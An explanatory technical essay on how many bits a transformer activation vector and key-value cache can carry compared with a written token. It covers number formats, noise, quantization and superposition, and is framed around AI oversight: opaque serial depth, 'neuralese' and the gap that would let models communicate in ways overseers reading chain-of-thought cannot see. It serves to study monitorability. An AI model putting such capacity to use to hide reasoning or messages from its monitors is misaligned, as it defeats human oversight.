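# How much information one activation vector can carry, and what that means for hidden communication

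## What an activation vector is and how information in it is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. At each stage of its computation, it holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text, called an activation vector or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024 and small by current standards, the list has 4,096 entries. Computers usually store each entry in 16 bits, so a vector takes up 65,536 bits. One token of the model's written output, which is a word or a piece of a word, carries at most about 17 bits.

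AI safety researchers care about this disparity because the people who oversee language models rely heavily on reading what the models write. Models that reasoned in vectors, or sent vectors to one another, might pass along a lot of information that no overseer saw. The size of a vector isn't enough to tell us whether they would, because the amount of information it holds depends on who put the information there and who is trying to get it out.

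### From text to vectors

The model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English. The model then uses a table to convert each token to an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs.

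The embeddings then pass through 32 layers. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on each position separately. Each part computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The vector after layer 20, for example, is the token's embedding plus everything the first 20 layers added.

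Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The channel is crowded because a single MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up room by erasing what earlier layers wrote.

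After the top layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to draw one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

Attention works by lookup. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value from each position's vector. The key serves as a label, and the value holds the content to be retrieved. For a later position, the model computes a query, compares it with the keys of earlier positions, and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the software saves them in the key-value cache. Llama-3.1-8B stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each 128 numbers long. That is 65,536 numbers per token over 32 layers, or about a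 million bits.

### Two routes from one position to the next

Suppose layer 20 produces a useful result at token 50. Layer 21 computes its keys and values for that token from layer 20's output, and these are cached. At token 51, layer 21 and the layers above it can therefore use the result, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. In general, a computation at position t and layer ℓ can draw on a past state at position t′ and layer ℓ′ only if t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call the saved results "depth-frozen" for this reason. The top layer's output never enters the cache.

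The other route runs through the written token. The result from layer 20 may influence which token the software draws, and that token's embedding then enters at the bottom and passes through all 32 layers. In a standard transformer (the architecture just described), nothing else carries information from a higher layer to a lower one. This route carries little information because it passes on only the identity of one token from a fixed vocabulary. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put the limit at the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 16.97 bits for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

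*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a model's mistake about the word "bank". A user tells the model that Fred took the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model talks sensibly about river banks. When then asked whether Fred will find an ATM at this bank, it answers that he very likely will. On their account, the model identifies the bank as a river bank only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later tokens can't access that result, so they fall back on the word's most common association. The exchange comes from a 2025 model, and Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often. More direct evidence comes from Biran and colleagues, cited by Tirosh and colleagues, who studied cases where a model resolves the first half of a two-step question too late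 for the remaining layers to finish the second. They found that feeding the late vector back into an earlier layer fixes up to 66% of these failures.

A model can get around the restriction by writing its intermediate results in a chain of thought. A thousand tokens can carry up to 17,000 bits back to the first layer, and an overseer can read every token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. They calculate that for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, this depth is at most 11,662 operations at the longest input the model accepts, so any longer serial reasoning has to go through tokens.

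The model retains more than 17 bits from each step, though, because the cache passes on a million bits of storage per token. Only the token route feeds information back in at the bottom layer, and the familiar comparison of 17 bits with tens of thousands applies only to that step from the top layer to the bottom.

Not every current model fits the two-route picture. Wang and colleagues feed the top layer's vector back in along with the token, while other designs replace the token with a hidden state, called a continuous thought. Kimi-K3, an open model, uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNets, and Redwood Research, in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, finds the resulting extra depth "somewhat concerning" for oversight. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers more than once per token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone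 so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Recurrent depth makes the stack taller but, as Mozer and colleagues point out, does not by itself open a path from higher layers at one position to lower layers at later positions. Still, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

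### Bits, entropy and information gain

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes three such questions, or 3 bits, and identifying one of N takes log₂ N bits.

The average information per outcome falls when some outcomes are more likely than others. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures this average in bits. If the next token is one of four candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. A token carries the full 17 bits on average only when all 128,256 possible tokens are equally likely, and ordinary text is far more predictable.

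Cross-entropy measures average surprise when the predicted probabilities may be wrong. A model that gives each of those four candidates a probability of 1/4 has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, which is 0.25 bits more than the entropy because the model's probabilities are wrong. For a particular text, researchers add up −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens. If the model gave each token in a 100-token text a probability of 1/8, the total is 300 bits.

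*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measures the information in a vector by how much the vector reduces a model's cross-entropy on a text, and calls this reduction the information gain. If the vector raises the probability of each of 100 tokens from 1/8 to 1/2, the total cross-entropy drops from 300 bits to 100, so the gain is 200 bits. Unlike a count of recovered tokens, this measure excludes what the model already knew. For example, if a model has memorized a famous speech, a vector that prompts it to recite the speech may contribute only a handful of bits, however long the speech is.

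Mutual information applies the same subtraction to averages over many cases. It is the uncertainty about one variable minus the uncertainty that remains once another is known, or I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose a text mentions one of eight equally likely cities, and one entry of a vector is positive for the four European cities and negative for the rest. Reading the entry reduces the uncertainty about the city from 3 bits to 2, so the entry has 1 bit of mutual information with the city.

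Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can deliver, on average per use, when the sender uses it in the best possible way. For example, a wire that carries one binary digit per use and flips it at random one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits. The definition assumes that the sender chooses the ideal code and the receiver decodes as well as is mathematically possible, but an actual language model may not do either.

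### What the weights hold

A model also stores information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes and every later conversation shares. Estimates of that storage are easy to mistake for estimates about activations. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. In the cleanest experiments, the training data were random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models' capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so storage can't be inferred from the number format alone.

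For a model with 8 billion weights, 3.6 bits each would come to about 3.6 gigabytes, though that extrapolates well beyond the model sizes that Morris and colleagues tested. This figure measures what a model retains from its training data, not how much a single activation vector can hold. The model computes a new vector at each position, and its contents depend on the text being processed. The weights still affect how much text a vector can convey, because they act as a codebook that sender and receiver share. The richer the codebook, the more text a few bits in a vector can call up. Information gain is designed to exclude the codebook's contribution from the measure of what the vector carries.

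### Who can read the vector

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so it can overstate what a real reader could learn from a vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but an analyst who cannot break it learns almost nothing from them.

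Usable information is measured relative to a particular reader, represented by a family V of prediction rules that the reader can use. It is the lowest cross-entropy that any rule in V achieves without the vector, minus the lowest achieved with it. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) observes that, in this case, scrambling a vector reversibly does not make it less useful. With a narrower family, scrambling can greatly change the amount of usable information.

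How much information a reader gets from a vector depends on how it reads the vector. Suppose a vector has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the secret is whether they match. A reader that multiplies the entries recovers the secret every time, so it gets 1 bit. A linear readout, which turns one fixed weighted sum of the entries into a probability by the usual logistic formula, gets 0 bits because its best forecast is always 50%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that highly nonlinear encodings can have high total information but low usable information.

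"How much is in the vector" can refer to four quantities. The first is the most the number format can hold, which is the vector's width times the bits per entry. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is the 65,536 bits above, enough in principle to encode 3,862 arbitrary tokens. Reaching this limit would require every pattern of bits to be a distinct, readable message, and nobody has built a model for which that is true.

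How much information can be decoded from a vector depends on the receiver, which could be the remaining layers of the same model or a second model that takes the vector as input. Researchers can test a receiver by searching for the vector that best makes it reproduce a given text, whether or not any model would produce that vector by itself. Kuratov and colleagues ran such searches and got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce as many as 1,568 tokens from one vector.

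In an ordinary forward pass, a model computes its vectors without any search, using a fixed number of layers that were trained for some other purpose, usually predicting the next token. Kuratov and colleagues report that even encoders trained specifically to pack text into vectors typically compress it losslessly by no more than about ten to one.

Another quantity is how much an outside observer can read, whether the observer is a person with the transcript, a linear readout or another model trained to interpret activations. The format ceiling limits this quantity as it limits the other two, but an observer may recover less than the receiver does. An overseer who has the weights can rerun the receiver on the same vector and see what it does next, but may still not know what information the receiver got from the vector. Hidden communication depends on the gaps between these quantities, because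 it requires a model to write, during ordinary operation, something that the receiver can decode and the observer cannot.

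## Upper limits set by number format and noise

The format ceiling comes from counting. A number stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values, so a vector of d such numbers can take at most 2^(d·b), and it takes d·b bits to pick out one of them. To turn this into a limit on text, suppose a model must be able to reproduce any text of L tokens from the vector alone. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L such texts. Each needs its own vector, because a deterministic receiver that gets the same vector twice produces the same text twice. So |V|^L cannot exceed 2^(d·b), and taking logarithms gives the token bound that Kuratov and colleagues state:

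L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. At 16.97 bits per token, that is about 1,931 tokens. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B are twice as wide, which gives the 65,536 bits and roughly 3,860 tokens mentioned earlier. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and a width of 16,384, has a limit of about 15,450 tokens.

These token counts apply to arbitrary strings of tokens. The limit in bits is fixed, but more tokens fit within it when the receiver can partly predict the text. If the receiver needs only 4 bits per token on average, 65,536 bits are enough for 16,384 tokens.

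Even that limit overstates the usable capacity, because it counts all bit patterns as equally useful. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers have only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. The gap is less than 0.01 near 1, but it is 2 between 256 and 512. About half of all the patterns represent numbers between −1 and 1, and many of these are so small that rounding erases them, along with any message they carry, when a layer adds them to much larger numbers.

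### Why width alone sets no limit

No machine reads a number to unlimited precision, so any finite limit on what a vector can carry has to come from an assumption about resolution. If the entries were exact real numbers, a single entry could hold the text of a whole library, with every character turned into digits and all the digits written after a decimal point, and the vector's width wouldn't matter. Popular accounts often leave out the number format. Quanta Magazine (2025), describing a model that feeds its hidden states back into itself, contrasts "the infinite possibilities of continuous numbers" with the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2.

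Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the limit for a simple case. Each of m entries lies between −R and R, and the receiver can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least δ. An interval of length 2R has room for at most 1 + 2R/δ such values, so the number N of distinguishable messages obeys

log₂ N ≤ m · log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each entry has 201 distinguishable values, or 7.65 bits, so 4,096 entries can carry about 31,300 bits. Raising δ to 0.1 makes the resolution ten times coarser but reduces the total by less than half, to about 18,000 bits. Capacity is proportional to the number of entries, so halving the width halves the capacity.

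### What noise leaves

A sharp cutoff at δ is a crude model of error. The usual model in information theory is the Gaussian channel, where the receiver gets each number plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. Let P be the average squared size of the signal and σ² that of the noise. The received number then has variance P + σ². Once the receiver knows what the sender sent, only the noise variance σ² is left. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v), and subtracting the second entropy from the first leaves ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per entry. For d entries the capacity is

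C = (d/2) · log₂(1 + P/σ²)

For a width of 4,096 and a signal-to-noise ratio P/σ² of 100, the limit is about 13,600 bits. At a ratio of 1, where signal and noise are equally strong, it is 2,048 bits. Carrying the full 16 bits per entry would require a ratio of about 4 billion. A ratio of 0.01 still allows 29 bits, so a weak signal hidden under ordinary content could matter.

Engineers can also use the formula to design a channel with low capacity. *GRIP* (2026) compresses each verified passage into four numbers and adds noise about as strong as the signal. For that design, the formula gives 2 bits per reasoning step, the low end of *GRIP*'s estimate of 2 to 4 bits.

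The formula assumes that the noise in each entry is independent of the signal and of the noise in other entries. Rounding error violates the first condition, since it depends on the number being rounded. If the noise in different entries is related, a receiver can use one entry to correct another, and the formula understates the capacity.

It also assumes that the signal's power is spread evenly over the entries, and an error here can be large in the other direction. When power is uneven, entry i contributes ½ log₂(1 + Pᵢ/σᵢ²). *Neural Spectral Capacity with Residual Context for Heterogeneous Resource Allocation within Transformers* (2026) gives a general version, which for a vector sent directly with added noise reduces to ½ log₂ det(I + Σₓ Σ_z⁻¹). Here I is the identity matrix, and Σₓ and Σ_z are the covariance matrices of signal and noise, so the formula also covers correlated entries.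 If the total power from the ratio-100 example stays the same but 99% of it goes into four of the 4,096 entries, the capacity drops from 13,600 bits to about 2,080. The four strong entries carry about 8 bits each, and the others are left with a ratio of only 1.

### How many bits per entry models need

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) compare the capacity of written and latent chains of thought in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A written chain of N tokens carries at most N·log₂|V| bits. A latent chain of T reasoning steps, each consisting of g vectors of width d, carries at most T·g·d·B_eff bits, where B_eff is the number of reliable bits per entry. A vector of 4,096 entries needs a B_eff of only about 0.004 to match one token, so it can easily carry more than a token. How much more depends on B_eff, which the paper does not measure.

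Much of the practical evidence comes from quantization, in which engineers store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, then check how much worse the model gets. A simple b-bit quantizer divides the range from the smallest entry to the largest into 2^b − 1 equal steps and rounds each entry to the nearest step boundary. *PhaseQuant* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works badly for activations because a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, especially at special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text. Suppose one entry is 150 and all the others lie between −1 and 1. A 4-bit step is then about 10, so all the other entries round to the same value.

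The standard remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding, which spreads the large value over many entries, and to undo the rotation afterwards. This helps because a quantizer's error depends on the largest entry. Rotation doesn't increase capacity when the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction.

Zhao and colleagues found another source of error, which rotation can't help with. In some early and late layers, the update is large compared with the running sum it joins. The quantizer's steps grow to fit the update, which rounds away the older, smaller content. They estimate that the ratio of older content to rounding error improves fourfold with each extra bit and falls with the square of the update's relative size. They therefore kept activations at 8 bits in the sensitive layers and 4 bits elsewhere. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, this consistently beat using 4 bits throughout,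 both at predicting text and answering questions, and brought the best existing method closer to 16-bit performance.

At 4 bits, a vector of 4,096 entries can carry at most 16,384 bits, a quarter of the ceiling at 16 bits. The 4-bit figure is a rough guide to the precision the models need for their ordinary work. It doesn't limit what a 16-bit vector can carry, because a receiver could be trained to read the bits that a quantizer would discard. In a system that runs at 4 bits, the limit applies to each quantized copy of the vector. Quantizers of this kind round the inputs to matrix multiplications. If the running sum stays at 16 bits, a later layer may pick up information that an earlier one missed.

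The unevenness also depends on the architecture. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with ones that lack the residual stream's running sum. The residual-free models kept their activations close to a bell curve and tolerated low precision much better, but performed slightly worse at full precision. The number of bits needed per entry therefore varies with the model's design.

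Engineers have stored the key-value cache at even lower precision. *SAW-INT4* (2026) is a 4-bit design for real-world serving, *FOSCAR* (2026) speeds up attention over 2-bit and 4-bit caches, and *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) aims for one bit per number. Even a cache compressed this far can hold far more bits than the token route. Llama-3.1-8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, so at one bit each it would still store as many bits per token as a 16-bit activation vector.

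Adding up the upper limits for several vectors can also count the same information twice. *ResidualQuant* (2026) studies looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models. The keys and values from one loop resemble those from the previous loop, so the method stores only the difference, in 2 bits per number. The same approach improved existing methods for 4-bit activations. In such a model, a second loop adds less new information than the size of its vectors suggests.

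Some tasks, however, cannot be done below a certain precision. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer that has to decide whether two strings of m binary digits are identical. If the transformer has one attention head that outputs a single number, and the input is laid out in a particular way, m/2 bits of precision, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient. Comparing strings of 16 digits takes 8 bits, and no choice of weights works with 7. Heads in real models are much wider (128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), so the proof sets no minimum for them. But it is a reason not to assume that a precision sufficient for a set of benchmarks is sufficient for every task.

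Adding noise gives a more direct measurement than rounding. Murphy (2026), in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, modified GPT-2 small so that each read of the residual stream returned a normalized copy with Gaussian noise added. Murphy then fine-tuned the model to imitate the original's predictions under a fixed total information budget, which training divided among the reads. The model stayed close to the original down to a budget of about 10,000 nats (14,400 bits) and got steadily worse below that. Training protected the final read, just before the output, most strongly.

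GPT-2 small has 12 layers with two reads each, plus a final read, so the budget averages about 580 bits per read. That is 0.75 bits for each of the vector's 768 entries, compared with the 16 bits per entry that the number format allows. By the Gaussian formula, a signal a little less than twice as strong as the noise can carry 0.75 bits per entry.

The 0.75 result for GPT-2 small does not establish a general value of B_eff for other models. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and the fine-tuning let it adapt to the noise. The noise is also fresh at every read, so several layers reading the same content can together get more from it than one layer could. The experiment measures what the model needs to predict text, and a vector made to carry as much information as possible could hold more.

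Real systems have some noise because the same model can compute slightly different vectors from the same text. Computers round their sums, so the result can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can change with the number of requests a chip is handling at once. Chips usually add at higher precision and round at the end, which reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them.

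A message in the last binary digits of each entry would therefore be unreliable if the receiver had to recompute the vector. This lowers the upper limit only slightly. If the last two of each entry's 16 bits varied at random, 4,096 entries could still hold 57,344 bits. Operators can also remove the variation by fixing the order of the sums, and copying the vector from sender to receiver preserves every bit.

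### Does a vector carry a thousand times more than a token?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story. In it, a fictional company switches its models to "neuralese" in March 2027. The models pass the vector from the residual stream back to their early layers, whereas today's models mostly pass back a written token. An appendix describes this as "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information".

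According to the appendix, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains 16.6 bits, about the size of one 16-bit number, and the residual stream contains thousands of such numbers. This comparison divides the format ceiling by the most a token can carry. Since 16 and 16.6 nearly cancel, the ratio is about the width of the vector. Any model with somewhat more than 1,000 numbers per vector therefore passes the test, regardless of what those numbers hold.

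Other assumptions give quite different multiples. The table uses a width of 4,096 and a token of 16.97 bits.

| Assumption | Bits per vector | Multiple of one token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 usable bits per entry | 65,536 | 3,862 |
| 4 usable bits per entry | 16,384 | 966 |
| Gaussian noise, ratio 100, even power | 13,600 | about 800 |
| Same total power, 99% of it in four entries | 2,080 | about 120 |
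| Gaussian noise, ratio 1, even power | 2,048 | about 120 |

All of these are still upper limits. Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors to store text in Llama-3.1-8B, and those vectors supplied fewer than 5,000 bits, or under 300 tokens' worth.

But 16.6 bits per token is also a maximum, and ordinary text carries much less. If a token carried only 2 bits in practice, a vector carrying 2,048 bits would again hold about a thousand times as much. A fair comparison also has to count all the tokens that the vector replaces. If it replaces 20 tokens of reasoning, the comparison is with up to 332 bits rather than 16.6. The true ratio for a given model could therefore be higher or lower than a thousand, and dividing one maximum by another can't show which.

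The figure also covers only the token route, not the cache. *AI 2027* makes this clear, but *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* overlooks the cache when it repeats the calculation as a measure of what text keeps from reaching the next forward pass. The figure doesn't apply to the recurrent depth that Hashim discusses either, because recurrent depth doesn't by itself send the top layer's vector on to the next token.

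The number of bits lost doesn't show whether they would have been useful. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raises the possibility that tokens divide the space of vectors into just the categories that matter, so that little of value is lost. It then casts doubt on this by arguing that units that began as human speech sounds are unlikely to be the best language for a machine that can use vectors.

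It also mentions that errors are easier to correct with tokens because tokens are discrete. When a model picks a token, small errors in the vector usually don't change the choice, and the next step starts from a clean embedding. If the vector itself is fed back in, its errors carry over to the next step. Over a thousand steps, these errors could build up unless the model learns to remove them. The number of reliable bits per step might then be well below what the Gaussian formula gives for a single use.

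## How superposition packs many features into one vector

Number formats and noise limit how many bits a vector can carry, but a model also has to arrange those bits so that its later layers can use them. Most research on this arrangement starts from a simple picture. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and the model gives each feature a direction, which is a fixed vector of length 1. The activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

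h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength in the current text. Nearly all the strengths are zero, because a passage about fishing, for example, is unrelated to most of the features a model can represent. This description is an approximation. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions.

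A vector with d entries has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more than d features by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and then rebuild the list. When features were rarely active, the networks learned to represent more features than the vector had entries, and the directions formed opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons.

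### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues work through an example in which a vector with one entry represents two independent features. Each feature has strength 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the entry is h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is active, and if h is −1, only the second is. If h is 0, either both features are active or neither is, and no decoder can distinguish these cases.

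A decoder can read the first feature as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0). Engineers call this operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a ReLU. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². To score the decoder, Shi and colleagues use R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p) and the average squared error is p², so

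R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If each feature is active 10% of the time, R² is 0.89. At 1% it is 0.99.

A linear readout does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When only the first feature is active, the estimate is a little over half the true value, and when only the second is active, it is nearly −1/2 instead of zero. R² is exactly 1/2 no matter how rare the features are, because the squared error and the variance shrink in proportion.

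The vector still contains the missing half. At p = 1%, the two features together carry about 0.16 bits, and h preserves about 99% of that. The result also depends on what the readout has to do. A probe that only has to decide whether the first feature is active can check whether h exceeds 1/2, and it makes the same mistakes as the ReLU decoder.

Sharing the number between two features gives a lower average error than using it for only one whenever p is below 1/2. If the model stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second, the total squared error averages p. If the features share the number and the model uses a ReLU decoder, the total squared error averages 2p².

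### Interference

With more features and dimensions, the simplest way to read feature i is to multiply h by wᵢ entry by entry and add up the results. This gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The first term is the strength of the feature being read. The rest is interference from other active features, and it depends on the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

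Once there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum: among n directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof uses the n-by-n table of all overlaps. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so it is at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n²/d − n across the other n(n − 1) squared entries, and at least one of them must be as large as their average.

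For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156, or about 1/64. It is practically the same for a billion features, so this bound alone hardly limits the number of features.

If a model tolerates somewhat larger overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates this number for real models, including Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096. Guha inferred from the similarities between the model's token embeddings that it tolerates an overlap of 0.0645. Only about 277 randomly chosen directions stay within that limit, but many more fit when an optimizer pushes them apart. A formula fitted to such experiments gives about 40 million, but this is a large extrapolation because the experiments used at most 32,000 vectors. Guha's simpler formula gives about 2 billion. Guha recommends using the estimates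 only to compare models, and they are estimates of how many directions could fit, not how many features a model has learned.

Even when each pair of feature directions overlaps only slightly, a decoder may be unable to tell which features were added together. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five directions that form a regular pentagon in a plane. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are active, each has a readout of 1.31 and the other three readouts are negative, so a ReLU decoder finds the right pair. If features 1 and 3 are active, their sum points exactly along direction 2, with length 0.62. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

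In 4,096 dimensions the overlaps are much smaller, but they add up. Suppose each overlap is about 1/64 and every active feature has strength 1. If the signs are random, the overlaps partly cancel, and k active features produce interference of about √k/64, which is 0.16 for 100 features. If the signs all agree, the interference is k/64, so 64 active features can make an absent feature look fully active. A model can therefore have exponentially many features available, but only a few dozen or a few hundred can be active together.

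### The width needed for k active features

The width a vector needs depends on how the receiver reads it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study receivers that use one fixed linear readout for each feature. They require each readout's error to stay below ε for every combination of at most k active features out of n, with strengths between −1 and 1. A width that grows as k² log n is enough.

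The construction chooses the directions at random, with every entry +1/√d or −1/√d. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features can't cause an error larger than ε, even if all the interference has the same sign. The chance that a given pair exceeds an overlap μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so d has to be about 4·ln(n)/μ² before a random choice is likely to keep every overlap within μ. Substituting μ = ε/k gives a d of about 4k²·ln(n)/ε². The k² appears because random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

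Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear scheme can do much better, since the width must grow at least as (k²/log k)·log(n/k). Their proof uses a table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to every feature. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table has high rank if its off-diagonal entries are all small. So if d is too low, any group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there are then enough of these pairs that some readout responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together causes an error above ε.

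This lower bound applies only when there are many more possible features than active ones. At ε = 0.5, the proof requires n to be more than 20k³, which means over 20 million possible features for 100 active ones. Passing each readout through a ReLU doesn't help much either, because if a ReLU can separate the texts that have a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the weighted sum can too.

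A receiver needs less width if it accounts for which other features are active. For example, it could find the strongest feature, subtract that feature's contribution from the vector, and read the rest without its interference. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, finds all the strengths together. Among the lists of strengths that would produce the vector h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width that grows as k log(n/k).

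The receiver must know all the directions, and the directions must nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination. Random directions meet this second condition with high probability, but Shi and colleagues point out that a trained network's directions have to be checked before the guarantee is applied. The exact version of the guarantee also assumes that the vector contains only the features. If the vector also contains noise, the error stays in proportion to it.

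The k² requirement comes from requiring every combination of features to be readable. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) instead takes the directions to be random and requires only that one combination, chosen independently of them, be readable with high probability. Interference then mostly cancels, and a width that grows as k log n is enough for a fixed linear readout.

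| Decoder | What it has to recover | Width grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readouts | Every combination of k features, with error below ε | k² log n |
| Fixed linear readouts | A combination picked independently of random directions, with high probability | k log n |
| Sparse optimization | Every combination of k features, exactly | k log(n/k) |

These formulas give growth rates and omit constants, which can be large. For a million features and an error below 0.5, the explicit version of Garg and colleagues' construction guarantees only 4 active features at a width of 4,096. For 100 active features, it needs 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own. With no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's lemma covers 26 active features at a width of 4,096 and 100 at a width of about 15,300.

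These widths are all sufficient, but a smaller one may also work. Vompa also modelled the interference as a bell curve with variance k/d and ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings. The approximation predicted the failure rate well where failures were rare. For 100 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the approximation implies that a threshold of 1/2 would detect nearly all of them but would also wrongly flag about 690 of the 999,900 absent features.

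The width that a trained network needs can grow in a similar way. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks ignored some features completely and packed the others into fewer dimensions than there were features. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. That width grew roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active, which matches the growth for sparse optimization. Beyond the critical width, the error fell in inverse proportion to the width.

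### From active features to bits

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000,000 features are active. The number of possible sets of 100 is the binomial coefficient C(1,000,000, 100), so identifying the active set takes log₂ C(1,000,000, 100), or about 1,470 bits. That is about the same as 87 arbitrary tokens. If each active feature also has one of 16 equally likely strengths, that adds 400 bits. The total of 1,870 bits is 3% of the format ceiling for a vector of 4,096 entries, and slightly less than the 2,048 bits that such a vector can carry when noise is as strong as the signal.

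For small k/n, specifying which k of the n features are active takes about k·log₂(n/k) + 1.44k bits. The width needed for decoding by sparse optimization grows in proportion to this number, so if each entry carries a fixed number of usable bits, no decoder could reduce the width by more than a constant factor. If fixed linear readouts must work for every combination of active features, the vector must be wider by roughly another factor of k.

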